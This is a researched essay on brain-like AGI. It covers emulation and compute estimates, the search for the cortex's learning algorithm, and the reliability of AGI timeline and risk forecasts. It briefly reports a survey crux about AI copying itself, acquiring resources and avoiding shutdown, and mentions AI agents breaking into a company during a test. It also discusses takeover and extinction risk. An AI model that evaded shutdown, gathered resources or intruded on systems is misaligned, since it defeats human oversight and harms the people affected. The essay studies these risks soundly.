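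That is less impressive than it sounds, because each reading from such a scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, and many different networks could give the same average. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore treat the human-scale models mainly as tests of whether the computing is feasible.

The biggest obstacle to emulating a person is probably recording the brain's activity. Researchers can spend years slicing and photographing a dead brain, but they have to record a living one quickly. In mice, the best methods capture about a million neurons at once, roughly 1% of the brain, and take only two readings a second, which is too slow to separate individual signals. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can't pick out single neurons more than about 1.5 millimetres down. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain may never be possible.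 They propose to learn how structure determines function in worms, fish and flies, then use those rules to work out what a mammal's neurons do from a map of the brain's structure alone. Nobody knows yet whether that will work.

The map would also be expensive. Reconstructing a neuron cost an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project and costs about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a person's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Lowering the cost of a human map to $10 billion would require another 860-fold reduction, to about 12 cents a neuron. These figures are rough, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace, while better software and new kinds of microscopy could lower the cost quickly. At current speeds, photographing one human brain within a decade would require about 30,000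 electron microscopes.

Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, by the report's estimate. More money would help a lot. Still, researchers haven't finished emulating a worm's brain, so they seem unlikely to produce a faithful copy of a person soon, unless other AI systems take over much of the research.

### Chips that imitate neurons

Some neuromorphic computers now have more than a billion artificial neurons. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion. Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University in China presented in 2025, has more than 2 billion, a number its makers compared to the neuron count of a macaque's brain.

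These counts measure how large a network the hardware can hold. The chips come without useful connections, so somebody still has to supply a network that does something. The number of neurons means little by itself. Lu's network, for example, has as many neurons as a person, but its makers tested it on matching scans and predicting how people would rate pictures.

Neuron counts are a poor measure of intelligence in animals too. An elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. About 69 billion of a person's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Only about 16 billion are in the cortex.

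Neuromorphic chips could still matter because of how they store information. An ordinary computer keeps its memory apart from its processors and uses much of its time and energy moving data between them. A brain stores what it has learned in the same synapses that process signals, and many neuromorphic chips imitate this by putting memory beside the circuits that use it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons takes around 10¹⁴ operations a second, which a single top graphics chip can manage. But the model needs one to two terabytes of memory, and the largest of these chips holds 0.288 terabytes. Storing the network therefore takes four to seven chips, which must also exchange signals fast enough to keep up with the simulation.

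### How much computing does a brain do?

Brain-like AGI needs enough computing power to do what the brain does, by whatever method. It doesn't need to simulate every charged atom in a neuron. Similarly, a pocket calculator adds two numbers almost instantly, but simulating the currents in its circuits as it adds them takes a great deal of computation.

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published the standard estimate in 2020. One of his methods counts signals crossing synapses. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a signal somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second on average. Multiplying the low figures together and the high figures together gives

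10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second.

A computer may need several operations to reproduce the effect of one signal. Carlsmith allowed for up to 100 and also considered other methods of estimation. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain.

A person who has lived for a billion seconds is almost 32 years old. At Carlsmith's rate, all the computing her brain has done comes to

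10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI systems, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, an LLM it released in 2025. That is 500 times the estimate for a human brain over a lifetime. On these figures, a company could already have enough computing to train one machine for 500 human lifetimes, or 500 different designs for one lifetime each.

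Byrnes thinks even this estimate is too high. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that the amount of computing the brain does is a good upper limit on what a machine would need. He puts it at 10¹⁴ operations a second, about what one gaming graphics card can do. At that rate, a lifetime takes 10²³ operations, and Grok 4's training used as many operations as 5,000 lifetimes. He also mentions much more extreme opinions. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a human-level machine would need extremely little computing, while a forecast on the website Metaculus put the requirement orders of magnitude above Byrnes's figure.

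The conclusion would hold even if Carlsmith's central figure were a hundred times too low. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, a lifetime of brain activity would take 10²⁶ operations, a fifth of what xAI used to train Grok 4. But Carlsmith couldn't rule out much higher figures, though he put the chance that matching the brain would take more than 10²¹ operations a second at less than 10%. At that rate, one lifetime would take 10³⁰ operations, or 2,000 times what xAI used.

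A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* accepted the figure of 10¹⁴ signals a second but objected that they are highly "sparse", meaning that most synapses are idle at any moment. Graphics chips reach their advertised speeds by doing the same thing to long, orderly rows of numbers, and they run much more slowly when they have to fetch a few scattered ones from memory. So a chip rated at 10¹⁴ operations a second may not keep up with 10¹⁴ scattered signals. Fugaku can perform more than 400 quadrillion operations a second, 400 times Carlsmith's estimate for a human brain, yet it simulated a mouse's cortex 32 times slower than real time. Much of that computation went into electrical detail that a brain-like AGI might not need, though nobody has shown how much a programmer could leave out.

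Speed matters as well as the total, because a machine learning at human speed would need 32 years to get a billion seconds of experience. To do it in three months, the machine would have to run about 125 times as fast as a person, which takes roughly 1.25 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A modern data-centre chip performs around 10¹⁵, so 125 chips would be enough in theory, and several times that number in practice. AI companies own hundreds of thousands of these chips. But the machine would also need experiences that arrive 125 times as fast, which it could get from text, video and simulated worlds but not from a robot body.

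The calculation also leaves out whatever evolution contributed. Some of Byrnes's opponents believe that evolution has in effect already trained the human cortex. If so, a machine that started with a blank cortex might need far more than a lifetime of learning to catch up.

### What would it cost to run?

The human brain uses about 20 watts. Byrnes imagines a machine that is a thousand times less efficient and works out its electricity bill at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour:

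20 W × 1,000 = 20 kW, and 20 kW × $0.10 = $2 an hour.

This would be cheaper than almost any human worker in a rich country. Assuming a thousandfold loss of efficiency may even be pessimistic. The gaming card in Byrnes's comparison performs 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second, so twelve of them would reach Carlsmith's figure. At about 450 watts each, they would use 5.4 kilowatts and cost 54 cents an hour to power. Neither cost estimate includes the price of the chips, and the sparseness problem could raise both. The first machines would probably cost far more than later ones. Byrnes discusses the view that the first human-level systems will barely reach that level on the world's largest computer clusters, and that their later efficiency matters less.

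If Carlsmith's estimate is roughly right, hardware is no longer what stands between people and a brain-like machine. The missing part is the algorithm.

### Finding the algorithm

Byrnes thinks that building a brain-like machine requires much less knowledge than understanding the brain does, because a learning procedure is much simpler than what it learns. He therefore rejects the common argument that such a machine must be very distant because neuroscientists are nowhere near understanding the brain. A full explanation of an adult's brain would have to include everything she knows, from how to tie her shoes to what her sister finds funny. Programmers who had the cortex's learning procedure would let the machine acquire its own knowledge. Engineers at AI companies already work this way. They write the procedure that trains an LLM but can't explain most of what happens inside the finished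 model.

They could also leave out a lot of biology. A neuron has to build itself out of proteins, feed itself and stay alive for eighty years, and much of neuroscience is about how it does this. A program doesn't have to do any of these things. But it is hard to know which details belong to the algorithm and which only keep the cell running. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central unresolved question for emulation, and say that hormones, the chemical signals that adjust whole regions at once, and the glial cells that surround neurons might matter. The problem is smaller for Byrnes, who needs only something that learns as well as the cortex does.

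He thinks the steering subsystem would be easier to replace because most of it isn't needed for intelligence. In *Two subsystems*, he points to people whose social drives differ greatly from the average, including people with autism or schizophrenia and a woman known as SM, who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions. They all have general intelligence, so he concludes that it doesn't require any particular set of social instincts.

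Byrnes thinks a capable machine might need only a few inborn drives. One is curiosity, and AI researchers have already written a lot about how to program it. But a machine with only curiosity might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds, so he expects it would also need something to draw its attention to people, perhaps a detector for human speech, which programmers could easily make with today's tools. He thinks a competent researcher might get the drives right after a couple of tries, or that doing so might turn out to be extremely hard.

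If kindness isn't necessary for intelligence, developers can build the intelligent part first, and Byrnes expects they will. The easier it is to replace the steering subsystem with something crude, the sooner a brain-like machine could arrive and the less likely it is to care about anyone.

Once somebody has the right algorithm, engineers still have to make it run fast, fix its faults and train it. Byrnes expects this to take only a couple of years. The history of LLMs suggests it could take somewhat longer. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared more than five years later. But developers now have far more chips and money than in 2017, and they would know from the start that the effort was worthwhile.

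Most of the uncertainty is about the learning procedure itself, which is why Byrnes offers his range of 5 to 25 years with a "shrug" and allows that it could take less time or more.

### Who is looking for it?

Hawkins's Thousand Brains Project has published a working system called Monty. It learns an object's shape by moving a sensor over its surface, much as a person learns the shape of a cup by touch, and several of its modules can vote on what the object is. Its developers have tested it on 77 household objects, such as mugs and tools. It can learn a new object from little experience without forgetting the old ones, which is difficult for ordinary neural networks. But recognising objects like these is a very small part of what a cortex does.

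The Astera Institute, a private foundation in California, has funded Byrnes's safety research and set up Obelisk, a laboratory to look for AI methods informed by neuroscience. Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started a company to build systems that learn a model of the world, as in the design he sketched in 2022. None of these groups has shown a machine that learns as broadly as a child.

A brain-inspired design can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the brain. In 2025, the company Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a very small network with a slow part and a fast part, imitating the different speeds at which brain regions operate. It did surprisingly well on visual puzzles after training on about a thousand examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle competition, then replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer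 of similar size and got nearly the same score. Most of the success came from having the network revise its answer several times.

These results are modest, but they don't show that the algorithm is far away. Researchers can map a connectome gradually, slice by slice, but half of a learning algorithm may not learn anything useful. A laboratory's results could therefore look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeded, or they could stay unimpressive for fifty years.

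### Are LLMs already brain-like?

If LLMs already worked like brains, the machines in this debate would already exist. Some neuroscientists have found similarities between the two. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people who were reading or listening to sentences. They gave each model the same sentences and fitted a simple formula that predicted a person's brain activity from the model's internal activity. They then tested the formula on sentences they hadn't used to fit it. In some of the recordings, the best models predicted nearly all of the variation that could be predicted despite the noise.

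In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues found a serious weakness in this kind of test. Researchers had often held back sentences at random, so a test sentence might come from the same passage as the sentences used to fit the formula. Brain recordings drift slowly, so measurements taken close together are similar whatever the person is reading. A dummy model based only on which sentences were close together in time beat the LLM. When the team held back whole passages instead, simple features such as the length and position of a sentence accounted for much of the remaining success.

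Some similarity probably remains, but it is weak evidence that LLMs and brains work the same way. Anything that predicts language well has to keep track of grammar and meaning, so two very different systems could end up storing similar information. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, matching the brain's activity makes a model at most a good simulation.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues considered another possible similarity between LLMs and brains, the "global workspace". The idea comes from a theory of consciousness in which many specialised brain processes work separately, and a small amount of information at a time enters a shared space where all of them can use it. If an LLM had such a workspace, it would resemble a brain in how it passes information around after training. That would not show whether it had learned the way a brain does, which Byrnes's argument depends on.

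LLMs and brains learn very differently. When a woman starts a new job, her synapses change every day as she learns, and after a year she is much better at the work. An LLM can use notes or whatever is in the conversation, but after release its network normally stays the same until its developers train it again. A brain-like machine's network would keep changing after its makers had finished testing it, and its goals might change too.

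LLMs also need far more text than people do. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A thirteen-year-old has probably heard fewer than 100 million words, which makes the difference more than 100,000 times. LeCun has replied to such comparisons that a small child takes in an enormous amount of data through her eyes. That is true, but blind children also learn to speak, so sight can't be the whole explanation.

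Byrnes adds in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that people invented language with no one to copy. He argues that billions of LLMs left alone for thousands of years couldn't invent language unless their training data already contained it. Nobody has run that experiment, and LLMs that learn partly by trial and error may need human examples less than earlier ones did.

One of Byrnes's commenters expected developers to gradually add lasting memory and more reinforcement learning to LLMs. If they do, people might disagree about whether the result is an LLM or a brain-like machine, and nobody could say exactly when brain-like machines arrived.

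### Two arrival times

Since LLMs differ from brains in these ways, powerful AI and brain-like AI may arrive at different times. An LLM with some additions might become able to run a company or a research programme before neuroscientists agree on how the cortex works. In that case, a forecast that brain-like machines are fifty years away could be correct without being a reason to worry less about AI in general. Alternatively, LLMs might stop improving before they reach that point, and the first AGI might come from somebody who discovers how the cortex learns.

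If another kind of advanced AI arrives first, it would probably affect when brain-like machines arrive. AI software has already cut the cost of mapping neurons, and a system that could do research by itself might find the brain's learning algorithm much sooner than people would. But if companies could already buy all the intelligence they wanted, they might have no reason to look for that algorithm. The success of LLMs has paid for huge numbers of chips that a brain-like algorithm could use immediately, but it has also drawn many researchers away from the search for one.

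Brain-like machines would also need partly different safeguards from LLMs, so someone who expects LLMs to become dangerous in five years and brain-like machines in forty has to plan for both dates.

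## How reliable are forecasts that the danger is near or distant?

Steven Byrnes has made one of the few forecasts specifically about brain-like machines. His range for superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years, or roughly 2030 to 2050. In the big surveys, experts predict when AI will reach some level of ability by any method. We can't learn from these surveys when somebody will find the cortex's learning algorithm, but they do show how well experts can predict AI at all.

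### The date depends on the definition

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people who have done exceptionally well at predicting political events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's latest dates for AGI. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour to run. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

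AI Impacts, a project that surveys researchers who publish at the main AI conferences, got an earlier date for what looks like a harder achievement. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the project's fourth survey, puts the date for a 50% chance of this at 2042. The 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026. One possible reason for the earlier date is that AI Impacts has told respondents to consider only what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

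The same survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the forecast was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task better than people can do every occupation too. The survey paper gives no firm explanation, but suggests that differences in definition and wording may explain part of the gap. People can therefore cite this survey as evidence that AI researchers think human-level machines are either 16 or 72 years away.

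To count as the "first general AI system" on the forecasting website Metaculus, a machine must pass as human for two hours with judges trying to expose it, answer exam questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car. In July 2026, the combined forecast of about 1,900 people for such a system was October 2032. The forecast for a "weakly general" system, which faces easier tests such as school mathematics and an old video game, was August 2028.

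The AI Futures Project forecasts something narrower still, an "Automated Coder". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The update moved the project's dates slightly earlier, though they had already moved a good deal. In April 2025 the project published a scenario in which AI fully automates coding by early 2027. Within months, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his own estimate to 2030, according to gcoleman86's critical newsletter post *The Cracks Start in 2027*. The post treats such changes as a sign that nobody knows. Forecasters should revise their estimates when the evidence changes, but three years is a large correction to a date only two years away.

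Scott Alexander, who helped write that scenario, separates what AI can do from what people use it for. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks there is only an even chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of AGI's arrival.

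Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, which defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person. About 22% said AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. But 52% of the same researchers said it requires a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% and 52% add up to 118%, at least 18% must believe both that AGI requires a breakthrough and that it exists or will within five years. So even people who expect AGI soon may be counting on a discovery that nobody has made, and a brain-like machine needs such a discovery too.

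Small changes in wording can mislead readers of a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that its experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It had actually asked them what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. If every expert was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the others to call it rapid, they would all have answered 25%. The institute revised its text after critics pointed this out, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

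Survey forecasts also depend on who responds. Only 10% of the people AI Impacts invited to its fourth survey responded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the forecast dates too early. But the survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because they now publish less. These researchers tend to expect faster progress than academics do, so leaving them out would make the dates too late.

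### Forecasts that came too early

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they were still far from that.

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram, whose Blue Brain Project was simulating pieces of rat cortex, told a TED conference in Oxford that an artificial human brain was possible within ten years. In 2015 his team published a simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons, while a human brain has 86 billion. The Human Brain Project, a large European programme he started after the talk, ended in 2023 without producing an artificial brain.

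These failures are real, but they can mislead when used to judge today's forecasts. If AGI hasn't arrived, every AGI forecast whose date has passed was too early. Someone who said in 1965 that AGI would take 200 years may turn out to be much further off than Simon, but we can't check that yet. The list of failed AGI predictions would therefore look one-sided even if forecasters erred equally in both directions.

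In a 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the oldest from 1950. They looked for patterns that could be assessed without knowing the true date. Over a third of the predictions put its arrival 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. This suggests that people choose a date close enough to be interesting but too far away to embarrass them soon. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, but AI Impacts later found an error in that comparison, so the finding is doubtful.

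The newest surveys fit the habit closely. The median date was 24 years away for the institute's experts in 2026 and 18 years away for the AI Impacts researchers in 2024. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports an older survey, from 2012 and 2013, in which the date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence fell between 2040 and 2050. That is close to the institute's experts' median date for AGI.

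The expected wait in the AI Impacts surveys has shrunk over time instead of staying at twenty years. In 2016 the 50% date was 2061, or 45 years away. It was 37 years away in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024, a fall of 27 years in eight. The largest drop, 13 years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT appeared, so the researchers were probably responding to what they saw, though they may have overreacted.

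### Forecasts that came too late

Forecasters can be wrong in either direction about narrower achievements, and recently they have often predicted dates that were too late. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, while experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

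The tournament's participants also forecast AI systems' scores on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the experts had given only a 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% chance of the scores that AI systems had reached by that June. The superforecasters had underestimated progress even more. In another of the institute's studies, most biosecurity experts expected AI to cross one critical threshold in 2030, but it had already done so by early 2025.

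AI nearly reached one forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey that produced it had closed. In April 2026, the best AI system on a benchmark run by METR, an AI evaluation group, could complete software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours, with 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how long those tasks would be by the end of the year, and the median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

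Forecasts about mathematics may have been further off. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses the fears this has raised among mathematicians. They will need time to check the results, but if even a few are correct and important, the 22-year forecast was far too long.

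Geoffrey Hinton told The New York Times in May 2023 that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even more, but that he no longer did. That week he gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". His revision shows that someone who has spent a career building neural networks, and knows as much about them as anyone, can still cut his estimate by decades within a short time. His earlier estimate may still turn out to be right.

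These misses should move our estimate for AGI less than they might seem to. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with clear answers, and developers work hard to raise their scores on the well-known ones. A system can do very well on such tests and still be unable to run a company. We would need separate evidence to show that forecasts of AGI are too late by a similar amount. But people who expect AGI to be distant often support that view with predictions of what AI won't be able to do in the next few years, and those predictions have a poor record.

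Some advances are also hard to foresee because they are sudden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. Discovering a brain-like learning algorithm could produce a much larger jump.

### Did the sceptics disagree about whether, or about when?

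In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI in the near future, but the experts thought extinction from AI this century much more likely, and months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to find out why.

The organisers chose 22 participants with opposing views on AI risk. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and others familiar with AI, whom the organisers expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of this group. The results therefore describe two opposed groups rather than researchers in general.

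For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two camps read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They discussed how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

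At the start of the discussion, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Some of that small change was unrelated to the discussion, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the way governments and the public had begun to respond to AI.

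The most useful question for resolving the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Even so, learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned participants. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. They also started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

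The camps disagreed much less about the distant future. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being. Both camps thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. Yet they differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned camp and 2450 for the sceptics.

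So they differed more about when than about whether. But time can't account for the whole gap, because the two questions covered different outcomes. If a 30% risk were spread evenly over a thousand years, the part falling between 2023 and 2100 would be

1 − 0.7^(77/1000) ≈ 2.7%.

The sceptics' figure for existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than twenty times lower, partly because the definition was very strict. It required extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a machine that took over governments but left everyone alive and at work wouldn't count. When the organisers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned camp's to 32%. The two camps still disagreed widely about this century. One sceptic added, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

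### What later surveys add

Later surveys partly support the idea that people disagree more about when than about whether. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI could come to improve itself but disagreed about when. Those in universities were more doubtful about explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies.

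The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel points the other way. Its superforecasters expect AGI slightly sooner than its experts do, but they think a catastrophe less likely. A Bloomberg article, carried in Greek by Insider.gr, gives the panel's median chances that AI will kill at least 10% of humanity. The 2022 tournament had asked nearly the same question:

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
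| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The superforecasters' estimate of the danger by 2030 rose tenfold, even though half as many years remained, while their estimate for the whole century barely changed. They seem to expect part of the danger sooner, but not much more danger overall. The experts' estimates fell, but the two groups of experts contained different people, so this may not mean that anyone became less worried. The superforecasters and experts all answered before OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test.

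The experts' answers depended heavily on how fast AI progresses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

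Other surveys give much higher figures, and definitions again explain much of the difference. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that 272 experts on a panel organised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But they counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, even if nobody died. The fourth AI Impacts survey asked, without setting a deadline, how likely AI was to lead to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median researcher's answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier.

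Differing definitions don't explain all the disagreement between forecasts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he thought extinction within a decade was more than 10% likely. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. They all considered the same outcome, which was extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60% to 80%, others called the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to give a number.

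### How wide should the range be?

The people who refused to give a number had some justification. Most evidence that some people forecast better than others comes from political questions settled within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead were far less accurate than over short periods, though they still did better than simple extrapolation on at least some kinds of question. Nobody knows how accurate forecasts are over fifty years.

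Refusing to guess doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to prepare, though, and the better forecasts already express a lot of doubt. The institute's date of 2050 is easy to misread, because it applies only if the panel comes to agree this century that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The experts also gave a 25% chance, on the same condition, that this would happen by 2039, and 75% by 2065. Multiplying gives a rough overall forecast:

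- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%
- not before 2100: 20%

These figures are only approximate, because they combine medians that may come from different experts. But the panel in effect considers AGI about as likely to arrive within thirteen years as not to arrive this century.

The range for brain-like machines should be at least as wide, since nobody knows how long the search for the algorithm will take. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI systems are on track to do most AI research within a few years. If that is right, and if these systems can also do neuroscience, a discovery that would have taken people until 2070 might come in the 2030s. If it is wrong, the search could go on for the rest of the century. Markram's promise and Hinton's reversal are good reasons to doubt anyone who is sure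 that the machine is close or sure that it is distant.

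## Why do some writers say that a far-off threat is no reason to panic now?

People who accept that nobody knows when a brain-like machine will arrive still have to decide what to do in the meantime. Several well-known scientists and writers have told the public to stay calm, but readers can easily confuse three different pieces of advice. "Do not panic" is advice about how to behave, and it can be good even when the danger is close, because passengers on a sinking ship do better if they walk to the lifeboats. "Do not worry" means that the danger is too small or too remote to deserve attention. "Do not prepare" means that work on safeguards today would be wasted. Advice not to prepare needs much stronger support than advice not to panic, because panic rarely helps anyone, while preparations such as lifeboats do help.

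### Who gives which advice?

Tony Prescott, a neuroscientist at the University of Sheffield, gave the mildest advice in *Why artificial intelligence isn’t a threat to humankind*, which the World Economic Forum carried in January 2015 without endorsing it. He saw no need to "hit the panic button just yet", but he thought it worthwhile to monitor AI's progress. He reasoned that people will always use better AI to improve themselves, so a malevolent machine would have to outwit people and their loyal machines together. He pointed out that teams of people and computers played chess better than either did alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, so the example no longer supports his argument. He also took for granted that the machines on our side would be loyal.

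In *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Scientific American, 2017), Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, told readers not to worry. He thought AI was developing so slowly that people had "plenty of time to build in fail-safe systems", though he didn't say who would build them or when. He also observed that predictions of apocalypse have a success rate of zero. That is true, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

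Dileep George gave similar advice in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015). He had helped Jeff Hawkins start Numenta and then co-founded the AI company Vicarious, so he was trying to build brain-like machines himself. He said that AI researchers were "a long way away" from anything that should concern the public, and that they had a duty to explain the difference between Hollywood and reality. He later signed the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines from 2017 that call for planning against catastrophic risks, so he doesn't reject preparation in principle.

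Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, came closer to saying "do not prepare". People usually quote only his quip that fearing killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In the fuller version in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said that Mars might be overcrowded and polluted in hundreds of years, and that someone might then ask how he could fail to care about the people dying there. He answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He didn't know whether AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and he saw no useful way to act on the possibility.

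Ng treated the distance of the threat mainly as a reason to spend his own time on other problems. In *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, Higginbotham (2016) reports him saying that he didn't object to committees studying the threat but didn't want to sit on one. He worried much more about jobs. According to Lynch (2017), he told an audience at Stanford that hype about evil AI was helping to whitewash the serious problem of people losing their work to software.

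Rodney Brooks advised people neither to worry nor to prepare. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he said it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years and called such worry "an immense waste of time". To show how far AI had to go, he used the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by a company he had founded. A Roomba avoids stairs and circles over a dirty patch until it is clean, but it has no concept of people and treats anyone in its path like any other obstacle. Brooks argued that a machine would have to understand people well enough to outwit them before it could be successfully malevolent. He thought that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentions of a lizard in thirty years.

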